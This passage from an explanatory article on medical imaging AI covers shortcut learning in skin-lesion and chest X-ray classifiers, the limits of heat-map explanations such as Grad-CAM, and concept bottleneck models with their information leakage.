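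The second well-known case involves the violet surgical pen that doctors often use to mark suspicious moles. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) used a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, to photograph 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking them. They then ran the photographs through a classifier approved in Europe as a medical device.

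| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles called melanoma (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| with ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| with ink, cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same throughout, so the ink must account for most of the extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the melanomas in the training images had ink around them more often than the harmless moles did. The AUC barely changed because ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike, so the melanomas still mostly ranked higher. But many harmless moles now exceeded the fixed threshold for calling a lesion melanoma. Oddly, the cropped photographs did better than the ones without ink. Perhaps something else in the surrounding skin had been affecting the scores, or perhaps the classifier works better when the lesion fills the frame.

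The third case dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers published many models that appeared to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Its 408 images of COVID-19 came from journal figures and websites, and its 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital, so any difference between those sources separated the two groups perfectly. The team also trained models on a second collection of images, all from one region of Spain.

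The models had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the collection they were trained on. On the other collection, DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.70 and 0.76, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The drop also occurred in models trained on the Spanish images, even though those images came from a single region.

Heat maps had highlighted the left and right markers, among other things, so the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For the X-ray without COVID-19, the model's estimate of the disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Very few of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. For the X-ray with COVID-19, the estimate fell but stayed at about 99%, so the marker can't have been the only influence. The models had probably also learned some real signs of the disease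 in the lungs, though the researchers concluded that these accounted for a minority of the models' performance.

### How researchers find shortcuts

**Testing at outside hospitals** exposed the problem in both X-ray cases. But accuracy can also drop because the outside hospital has different patients or labels its images differently. For example, some patients who test positive for COVID-19 have normal-looking lungs, and no model could be expected to detect the disease in them. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out this explanation by counting only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and accuracy still dropped.

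**Masking or changing part of the image** gives a clearer answer, because the rest of the image stays the same. The cropped moles and the swapped markers are examples. But the researcher must first suspect a particular feature, and some shortcuts aren't in one place. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. (The regions are less independent than this suggests, because the network's value for each one also draws on neighbouring parts of the image.) Covering the marker in the corner would have left most of this information untouched. Removing everything except the lungs may not be enough either. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) describes how Bassi and Attux did this before classifying the images and still found signs of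 bias from the database.

Researchers can also test the dataset before anyone builds a product from it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest* (2023) used "shortcut detectives", models that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the images with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other shortcuts. In an interview with Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital contribute images both with and without the disease, which would have removed the worst problem in the COVID-19 data.

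**Generating altered images** avoids the need to guess in advance. DeGrave later led an audit of this kind for skin cancer. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint, examined five programs on the task of telling melanomas from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps for consumers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The other three were academic or competition classifiers. The audit worked as follows:

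1. For each program, the researchers trained a second model to alter a photograph until the program's output switched between benign and malignant. The altered photograph had to look realistic and stay close to the original, and the training discouraged changes that didn't affect the output.
2. They used this model to make a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph.
3. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which version was which, said which looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they could see.
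4. The researchers counted which features appeared more often in the malignant versions, over thousands of images.

The dermatologists noted darker pigmentation more often than any other difference for all five programs. Darker pigmentation nearly always pushed the output towards melanoma, which is also how dermatologists interpret it. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which it had never trained on. Both apps and one of the academic classifiers also responded to atypical pigment networks, the irregular meshes of brown lines that count towards melanoma on the seven-point checklist.

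The audit also found features that dermatologists would question, including the texture of the skin around the lesion and the colour balance of the photograph. In Stanford HAI's account of the work, Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, adds that a classifier had wrongly associated hairiness with melanoma. Freckled and sun-damaged skin is associated with a higher risk of melanoma, so the surrounding skin might be a legitimate clue. Colour balance is hard to defend because it depends on the camera and the lighting.

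The audit gives a better picture of these programs than an accuracy figure could, but its counts need careful interpretation. They depend partly on what dermatologists notice, so they may underrate a subtle change that has a large effect on the output. The two versions of a photograph can also differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each feature. The method also requires access to the model itself, which developers of other programs refused to provide. A hospital that wanted to audit a product this way would therefore need the vendor's cooperation.

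Researchers have since extended the technique to other specialties. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025) applies it to images of the retina, and *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) applies it to microscope slides of tumours.

### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

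The models in the early cases each learned one task from one collection of labelled images. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which developers train on a large collection of scans and their reports and then adapt to many tasks. Training on more data might make these systems less reliant on shortcuts.

In an August 2026 preprint, *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained on CT scans and reports from 38,317 patients. They extracted 376,194 short observations from the reports, and the model described each new scan by how closely the scan matched each observation. For each of 221 diagnoses in patients' health records, they then trained a simple classifier on these descriptions and identified the observation that most closely matched the classifier.

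Only 97 different observations filled the 221 top places. A phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Age probably explains the link with the first two, since older people have more calcium in their arteries and higher rates of both conditions, but the link with depression is less obvious.

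This shortcut differs from a marker or a patch of ink because the calcium is a real finding that a radiologist who checked the scan would see. If she knew the classifier relied on it, she would agree that the calcium was there but reject it as evidence of a urinary tract infection.

Wu and colleagues also tried restricting the classifiers to observations that clinicians had specified as relevant. Across 86 diagnoses, the average AUC was 0.751 with the restriction and 0.741 without it, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy. This is encouraging, but these AUCs are modest, and a restriction might reduce accuracy more in a better model. The ranking also shows which observation is most closely aligned with a classifier, but this is weaker evidence than Winkler's photographs, where the researchers changed one thing and the output changed with it.

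### Errors from rare and atypical disease

A model can also go wrong without relying on a shortcut. Some melanomas have almost no pigment and look pink. A model that treats dark pigmentation as a warning sign may give such a melanoma a low score, even though dermatologists accept that feature. It is applying a good general rule to an exception, and a human reader can make the same mistake.

A researcher can tell the two kinds of error apart by keeping the lesion the same and changing everything around it. If adding ink changes the diagnosis, the error comes from a shortcut. A program that has misjudged a pink melanoma will probably give it a low score with or without ink, and on any camera.

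Cropping the image or balancing the data can remove a shortcut, but a model needs more examples of a rare disease to learn it, and those are scarce. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, says that public collections of skin images contain few rare cases, a limited number of malignant lesions and few images of dark skin. Developers can fill some of the gaps with artificial images, but the review warns that these may contain unrealistic textures or repeating patterns. A classifier could learn those as new shortcuts.

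Overall results often mix the two kinds of error. All five programs in the skin audit performed poorly on DDI, an image collection that none of them had trained on and that includes rare diseases and a wide range of skin tones. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues suggest that the rare diseases, the range of skin tones or other differences between DDI and the training images could explain the results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare rare and common lesions on similar skin, photographed in the same way.

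Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that many of the NIH X-rays labelled as collapsed lung already show one. A model trained on those images may learn to detect the tube. It would then tend to miss the patients who need the diagnosis, such as those who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet.

### When the test set contains the same shortcut

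Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing. In the two-hospital example, a test set from the same hospitals would have the same markers and the same pneumonia rates of 30% and 1%, so the AUC would again be 0.78. More test images from A and B would only make that estimate more precise.

An outside test set can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't work there. Chest tubes are a sign of treatment everywhere, so a model that relies on them could do well at any hospital whose images include treated patients. Similarly, calcium in the arteries would probably track age at any hospital. In the COVID-19 study, patient positioning differed between the positive and negative images in both collections, so some of the 0.70 to 0.76 that the models achieved on outside data may have come from shortcuts too.

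A stricter test compares patients who have the disease with otherwise similar patients who don't. Wu and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model studied by Badgeley and colleagues. Its AUC for detecting fractures fell from 0.78 to 0.52, barely better than chance, after the researchers matched patients on personal characteristics and on how the hospital had handled them.

But researchers can match patients only on variables they have thought of and recorded. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut even within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues discovered how the network told the X-rays apart only afterwards, when they inspected the images by hand. The two departments used machines from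 different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

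## Do heat maps show why a model reached its diagnosis?

Radiologists see heat maps more often than any other kind of explanation. Heat maps are *post-hoc explanations*, meaning that a separate calculation produces them afterwards for a model that was not designed to be understood. A map that highlights a marker in the corner of the image could reveal a shortcut that the score doesn't show.

### How Grad-CAM computes a heat map

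One of the most common methods is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It works on convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier. These networks slide many small filters over the image, each responding to some pattern, and then apply more filters to the results. The last layer of filters produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each number in a feature map shows how strongly one learned pattern is present in one part of the image, and the rest of the network turns these numbers into a score.

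Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight. For every cell of the map it computes the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. The weight is the average gradient over the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here y is the score for the class of interest, such as cancer, Aᵏ is feature map number k, and Z is the number of cells in it. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

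heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. Each cell covers a quarter of the mammogram, and the mass is in the upper right. The gradients average 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2.

| Quarter | Map 1 | Gradient, map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient, map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper left | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
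| upper right | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| lower left | 2 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| lower right | 0 | 0.3 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The software stretches this grid to the size of the mammogram and colours it, so the radiologist sees a bright patch in the upper right and a faint one in the lower left.

The patch is blurry because the grid is coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues used 14-by-14 grids. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses a convolutional network that produces 10-by-10 grids. On a mammogram 240 mm high, each cell of a 10-by-10 grid would be 24 mm high, so the whole 14 mm mass could fit inside one.

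The heat map also omits evidence against cancer. Two quarters in the example lowered the score, but they look the same as a quarter that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and keeping them made the maps less precise. Reyes and colleagues note that later researchers disputed this choice because covering up negative evidence changes a model's output.

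Some networks calculate their score by averaging each feature map and adding up the weighted averages. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in such a network, the values in the heat map, before negative ones are set to zero, add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. A bright patch therefore doesn't give a radiologist independent confirmation of a high score.

### Other ways to make a heat map

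**Integrated Gradients** starts from a reference image, often a blank one, and fades in the real image in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and it combines these measurements into one value per pixel. The values add up to the difference in score between the real image and the reference.

**LIME** divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them and records the model's score each time. It then fits a simple formula to these scores, with one weight per patch. LIME requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so a hospital could in principle use it on a commercial product whose maker keeps the network secret. Its results can depend on the user's settings.

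**SHAP** divides the model's score among patches of the image, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Each patch's share is the average change in the score when that patch is added to different combinations of the others. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the software estimates each share from a sample.

These methods define importance differently and can disagree about the same image. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method's maps concentrated on the chest. For their convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlations with the other two ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against believing whichever map fits their own reading when two maps conflict, because a map chosen for agreeing with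 them can't also serve as a check on the model.

To explain a diagnosis, a heat map would have to highlight the lesion, change when the model changes, and show which features of that region mattered.

### Does the colour fall on the lesion?

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. One group of radiologists outlined each finding, and a second group marked the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did worse than the second group. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

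Chapagai and colleagues confirmed the gap on 520 findings from the same benchmark. They counted a hit when the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline. The hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes the image as a grid of patches. The radiologists' hit rate was 88.8%.

Researchers can also test a heat map without a radiologist's outline by adding an artificial lesion to an image. *Pathology Transport* (2026) added a cloudy patch at known positions in images of normal lungs. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the patch 57% of the time. The hottest point from the paper's own method did so 17% of the time, barely better than a random map.

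Hit rates differ widely between findings, which the average doesn't show. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the convolutional network's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH hospital but only 5.3% of pleural thickenings (a thickened lining of the lung) at two hospitals in Hanoi. But hearts are in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a map could hit them without depending much on the individual image.

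A study from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, accepted at the medical image computing conference MICCAI 2026, tested this possibility on four *vision-language models*, which take images and text and answer in text. The researchers compared the models' heat maps with radiologists' markings and with simple templates that show where each finding usually occurs. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report, the heat maps were no more accurate than the templates on typical cases. But two models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, used the individual image to locate findings that were far from the usual pattern.

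The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that localisation got worse when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. If so, the heat map can't support the diagnosis.

The two radiologists in the study also preferred MedGemma's maps, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked regions. The researchers think a broader patch may be more useful because radiologists also examine the tissue around an abnormality. Two radiologists are too few to show what radiologists generally prefer, but their ratings suggest that overlap with an outline is an imperfect measure even of plausibility.

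Other results for vision-language models are worse. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), no method placed more than 22% of a map's total weight inside the radiologist's outline. For MedGemma, 3.7% of the attention fell inside the true box, less than the 5.2% inside random boxes placed far away. Ordinary chest X-ray classifiers did clearly better than chance in the same tests. The vision-language results are hard to reconcile with the Hyderabad result, and the difference may come from the images or from how each team extracted the maps.

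### Does the map change when the model changes?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a test that replaces a network's weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains its reasoning should change completely. Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produce much sharper maps, but these barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. Their maps tend to trace the edges in an image, so they look sensible whatever the network has learned.

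In 2021, Arun and colleagues applied the check to X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs. They also tested whether the maps located the disease and whether they stayed similar when the researchers retrained the same model or switched to a different architecture. All eight methods failed at least one test.

Recent results are mixed. Chapagai and colleagues randomised the last part of their two networks, and the new Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 and −0.13), so both networks passed. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) applied the check to Integrated Gradients. A DenseNet-121, the same type of convolutional network that Chapagai's team used, marginally failed with a correlation of 0.51, while two other networks did better. The DenseNets in the two studies differed in both training data and heat map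 method, so a pass in one study doesn't guarantee that another product would pass.

Passing the test shows only that the model's weights influence the map, which could still highlight the wrong regions most strongly. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested this by covering each cell of a 16-by-16 grid with the image's average brightness and comparing the changes in the model's score with the heat map. The paper cites correlations of only 0.21 and 0.17 from earlier work on Grad-CAM-type maps for two standard classifiers. These figures may be somewhat too low, because a grey square on an X-ray is unlike anything in the training data and can change the score for that reason alone.

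One mapping method in the paper produced more plausible maps than the alternative, in that they agreed more with the radiologists' boxes, at least under a lenient definition of overlap. But the maps were also less faithful, because they agreed less with the classifier.

### Does the map show what mattered about the region?

Even if a heat map passes both tests and highlights exactly the 14 mm mass, the radiologist can't tell from it whether the mass's shape, margin or density raised the score, so she can't check the model's reasons against the BI-RADS criteria.

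If map 1 in the worked example responds to radiating lines, the network relies on the margin. Another network's map 1 could respond to dense tissue and contain the same numbers. Its heat map would be identical, with 1.8 in the upper right and 0.4 in the lower left. Grad-CAM loses the difference when it adds the feature maps together. Displaying the feature maps separately wouldn't help much, because nobody has labelled them "radiating lines" or "dense tissue".

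Selvaraju and colleagues recognised this limit in their own method, Grad-CAM. When a network labelled a picture "tiger cat", Grad-CAM located the cat, but the map was too coarse to show why the network had chosen that kind of cat. They combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation to show details such as the stripes. The combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, was one of those that later failed the randomisation check.

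Even a sharp and faithful heat map would not always show which sign the model used. The shape and margin of a mass are both visible along its edge, so a bright line there could reflect either one. Identifying the sign requires a different kind of explanation, or a model that predicts the signs itself.

*Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) compared vision-language models' attention maps for pairs of scans taken with and without contrast agent. It selected pairs for which a model answered a question correctly from the scan with contrast agent and wrongly from the one without. On brain and breast MRI, the maps for the right and wrong answers had similarities of about 0.69 to 0.74, where 1 means the same pattern. The exact figures are hard to interpret because two maps of the same organ would probably resemble each other anyway. Still, the model could attend to much the same places and reach different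 answers.

### Right region, wrong diagnosis

A heat map could still be useful without identifying any signs if it looked odd whenever the diagnosis was wrong. Jin and colleagues called this informative plausibility, and none of the 16 methods they tested had it.

According to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a vendor's report on its own radiology model, the model attended to the correct region in 90.2% of chest X-ray cases but answered correctly in only 61.2%. The report presents this as evidence that the model uses the image. But in at least 29% of cases, the model attended to the correct region and still answered wrongly. These cases make up about three-quarters or more of the 38.8% it got wrong, and a radiologist who trusted the answer because the heat map highlighted the correct region would have missed these errors.

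Zain and colleagues found something similar in ordinary classifiers. When a model gave an X-ray the wrong label, its heat map still tended to highlight a region that was abnormal in some other way. A radiologist who checked that region would find disease there and be wrongly reassured about the label.

The largest test comes from Chapagai and colleagues, who trained two networks on NIH images and applied them to 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were false alarms, depending on the network and hospital. They tested whether heat maps concentrated on the chest accompanied correct findings more often than false alarms. They scored this like an AUC, so 0.5 means the map does not help tell them apart.

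For the convolutional network at the NIH, the heat map scored 0.484, while the model's confidence (how far its score was from the decision threshold) scored 0.646. In Hanoi, the map scored higher, at 0.618, but still below confidence, at 0.685. There, 56.6% of the network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the most confident half of the positive findings reduced the error rate to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, the same selection by heat map slightly raised the error rate.

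The team also built a warning system at the NIH that combined the model's confidence with its heat maps. In Hanoi, including the heat maps made the convolutional network's warnings less accurate, because the relation between concentrated maps and correct findings had reversed. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to discover this reversal, and Chapagai and colleagues would rather use those cases to adjust the model's thresholds and confidence scores.

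The study's measure of a sensible map is crude because colour anywhere on the chest counts. A radiologist would notice colour on the wrong lung, but the study had no radiologists look at the maps. The NIH labels also came from written reports and contain mistakes, so some of the apparent false alarms in the NIH images were probably real disease. But five radiologists labelled each Hanoi image, and the map was still the weaker signal.

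### Pointing out findings and debugging models

Heat maps are more useful for pointing out a finding than for explaining it. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a Thai chest X-ray system on 4,549 cases that radiologists had annotated. Although the developers had trained the system only on labels for whole images, its heat maps located 89% of lung opacities and 83% of nodules. They located only 64% of collapsed lungs, which often show up as a thin line at the edge of the chest.

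The paper argues that heat maps can speed up a radiologist's verification. This is plausible for a nodule, because she can look at the highlighted area and decide whether a nodule is there. The map doesn't have to reflect the model's reasoning for this, since she is checking only the image. It serves the same purpose as the box drawn by a detection device. If the map highlights the wrong place, she loses a little time, but she may also miss a nodule if she stops looking elsewhere.

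Developers can use heat maps to find faults. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 maps from a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. They considered 54.3% acceptable, but in another 26.7% the colour missed the disease altogether, usually falling on pacemaker leads or other hardware instead. A developer can then erase the leads and rerun the images to find out whether the fault is in the model or only in the maps.

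Heat maps gave DeGrave and colleagues the idea for their marker swaps in much the same way, but a marker is easy to recognise as irrelevant once a heat map highlights it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on artefacts they had planted in the images, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to somebody who didn't know what to look for. The explanation methods were ineffective, especially for artefacts such as a blurred background, which doesn't appear as a distinct object. Heat maps could also suggest that a model relied on an artefact when it didn't.

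Several shortcuts already found in chest X-rays would be hard to spot on a heat map. Differences in sharpness or contrast affect the whole image, so they can't be marked in one place. If a network recognised the hospital from the lungs, the map would look normal. A chest tube is visible, but on a coarse map, colour on the tube would also cover part of the collapsed lung beside it, and a radiologist with no reason to suspect the tube would probably accept the map.

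## Can a model be made to decide through the criteria clinicians use?

Heat maps don't name the signs behind a score, and an ordinary classifier doesn't have to compute signs such as margin or density separately. Developers can instead build a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named clinical signs (called "concepts" in machine learning), such as a spiculated margin, and then computes the diagnosis from those predictions. The signs form a bottleneck because nothing else about the image is supposed to reach the diagnosis.

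### From image to signs to diagnosis

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned an approach that earlier researchers had used for particular tasks into a general method. One function, g, predicts the signs from the image x, ĉ = g(x). Another, f, predicts the diagnosis from those predicted signs alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). In practice g is a deep network, as opaque as any other, while f is a small network or a simple formula. A clinician can't follow how g predicted "spiculated", but she can check the prediction by looking at the margin herself.

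The developer needs training images that come with both the true diagnosis y and the true signs c. Training tries to reduce the error in the signs, L_C, and the error in the diagnosis, L_Y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- **Independent training** teaches g to predict the signs by minimising L_C(g(x), c). Separately, it teaches f to predict the diagnosis from the true signs by minimising L_Y(f(c), y).
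- **Sequential training** teaches g in the same way, then teaches f on g's predictions instead of the true signs, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint training** teaches both at once, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). The developer chooses λ, which sets how much errors in the signs count.

As λ approaches zero, the jointly trained model becomes an ordinary classifier, because nothing makes its intermediate values correspond to signs.

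The medical test used 36,369 knee X-rays. The model graded osteoarthritis on a four-level scale from ten signs, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The root-mean-square error, an average that penalises large misses more heavily, was 0.435 grades with independent training and 0.418 with the other two methods. An ordinary classifier's error was 0.441, so working through the signs did not make the model less accurate.

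The researchers then simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted signs with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two signs reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best once they had corrected all ten signs, because its f had learned from true signs. But a joint model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse after correction. Its intermediate values did not match the real signs well, so f had not learned to use the true ones.

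Looking for the signs inside an ordinary classifier after training worked less well when Koh and colleagues tried it on the knee X-rays. The signs they recovered were less accurate (an error of 0.68, against 0.53 in the bottleneck models), and there was no clear way to correct one of them and see the grade change.

Knee osteoarthritis suits this approach because radiologists assign the grade from these same signs. With cancer, a biopsy settles the diagnosis and the signs are only evidence for it.

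Koh and colleagues also tested whether predicting signs protects against shortcuts. They gave each bird species its own type of background in the training photographs, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test photographs. The ordinary classifier got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. A sign such as a black wing occurs in many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training. A medical dataset may not offer that protection. If most of the spiculated masses came from one manufacturer's machine, g could learn to treat the look of that machine's images as evidence of spiculation.

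### Correcting a melanoma score

The seven-point checklist for melanoma, published in 1998 for moles seen through a dermatoscope, illustrates how a correction works in practice. The checklist's developers studied 342 lesions, including 117 melanomas, and chose seven signs that were frequently associated with melanoma, according to *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021). *Integrating Clinical Knowledge Graphs and Gradient-Based Neural Systems for Enhanced Melanoma Diagnosis* (2024) gives the points for major and minor signs.

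| Signs | Points for each |
|---|---|
| Major: atypical pigment network, blue-whitish veil, atypical vascular pattern | 2 |
| Minor: irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular blotches, regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded) | 1 |

A lesion with a total score of 3 or more counts as suspicious. A developer can train g to predict the seven signs and use the published scoring rule as f.

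Suppose the model reports a blue-whitish veil and irregular dots in a photograph of a mole, and none of the other five signs. The veil scores 2 and the dots score 1, so the total is 3 and the output is "suspicious". The dermatologist looks at the mole and agrees about the dots, but finds that the veil is actually a reflection from the skin. She changes the veil to "absent", the total falls to 1, and the output changes to "not suspicious".

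A heat map doesn't allow this check, because it neither names the veil nor lets her remove it and see the effect.

But if there was a veil and she missed it, she has cancelled a correct warning. The model shows which criterion it and the clinician disagree on, but not which of them is right. The criteria also have limits. *Bulk Production Augmentation Towards Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis* (2021) cites a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 76.2% for 40 experts using the checklist, so they missed a quarter of the melanomas.

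### How much accuracy the signs cost

Two recent papers measured how accuracy in breast imaging changes when a model has to derive its diagnosis from the signs. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) used ultrasound images and mammograms. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller ultrasound collection. Both compared an ordinary classifier with a bottleneck version of a similar network.

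| Test | AUC, ordinary classifier | AUC, diagnosis from signs only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmanani and colleagues, ultrasound | 0.935 | 0.918 |
| Harmanani and colleagues, mammography | 0.824 | 0.818 |
| Tonmoy and colleagues, ultrasound | 0.874 | 0.869 |

The largest loss, 0.017, means the bottleneck model ranks about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion in the wrong order. The other two losses are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model, so they may not be real.

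Accuracy can drop much more when the signs don't contain enough information. On bird photographs, the bottleneck reduced the accuracy of Harmanani and colleagues' model from 85.7% to 67.0%. Distinguishing 200 species takes more detail than distinguishing benign from malignant, so a fixed list of signs is more likely to leave out something important.

### How information leaks through the signs

A small loss of accuracy isn't always reassuring, because the model may be using information that the signs don't contain. A network usually gives each sign a number between 0 and 1 instead of marking it present or absent. To a clinician, a veil at 0.61 means the same as a veil at 0.64, but f can treat the two numbers differently, and joint training can lead g to use such differences to pass extra information to f.

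Suppose two moles both have a veil, but only one is a melanoma. If g outputs 0.64 for both veils, f can't distinguish the moles and assigns each diagnosis a probability of 0.5. If g instead outputs 0.61 for the harmless mole and 0.64 for the melanoma, f can learn a boundary between those values and assign the right diagnosis a probability of 0.9 in both cases. A common measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the right diagnosis. By this measure, the error for each mole falls from about 0.69 to 0.11.

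| | Veil at 0.64 in both | Veil at 0.61 and 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the signs, both moles | 0.893 | 0.941 |
| Error in the diagnoses, both moles | 1.386 | 0.211 |
| Total, with λ = 1 | 2.279 | 1.152 |

The error in the signs rises by 0.048, while the error in the diagnoses falls by 1.175, so training favours the second arrangement. The difference between 0.61 and 0.64 could encode anything in the image, including surgical ink. The dermatologist sees a veil in both photographs, agrees with the model both times, and has no reason to suspect that the diagnosis depended on the ink.

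This is *leakage*, in which the predicted signs carry information about the diagnosis beyond what the signs mean. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies it as a form of shortcut learning. It may be harder to catch than the shortcuts in ordinary classifiers, because the model also lists signs that the clinician can confirm.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) demonstrated leakage by training models with only one sign in the bottleneck. The jointly trained model made far smaller errors than a predictor given the sign's true value, so its bottleneck must have carried information beyond the sign. Models trained independently or sequentially performed about as well as the predictor given the true value, because their g was trained only to predict the sign.

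However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage in sequential training too. In an artificial task where guessing would be right 60% of the time, a sequentially trained model reached 95.9% accuracy from the predicted values of three signs. Its g wasn't trained to encode the answer, but the predicted values still varied with the position of each case in the data, and f learned to use that variation. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise that reduces leakage. Independent training keeps the signs closest to their human meaning, but it tends to be less accurate because f receives g's mistakes only when the model is in use.

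*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against eliminating all leakage. It distinguishes leakage between signs, where the value for the veil also carries information about the dots, from task leakage, where it carries information about the diagnosis. It defines task leakage as I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), meaning that the predicted value of sign i reveals more about the diagnosis than the true sign does. It notes that accuracy can fall substantially when some models can use only the bottleneck. This is a reasonable defence if only accuracy matters, but task leakage defeats the purpose of showing the signs to a clinician, because she can't check information that doesn't correspond to a named sign.

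A hospital could test whether a model leaks by predicting the diagnosis from only the signs least related to it, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes. If the predicted values of those signs work much better than their true values, the predicted values must contain extra information. The paper explains that accuracy figures won't reveal leakage because it doesn't directly harm performance.

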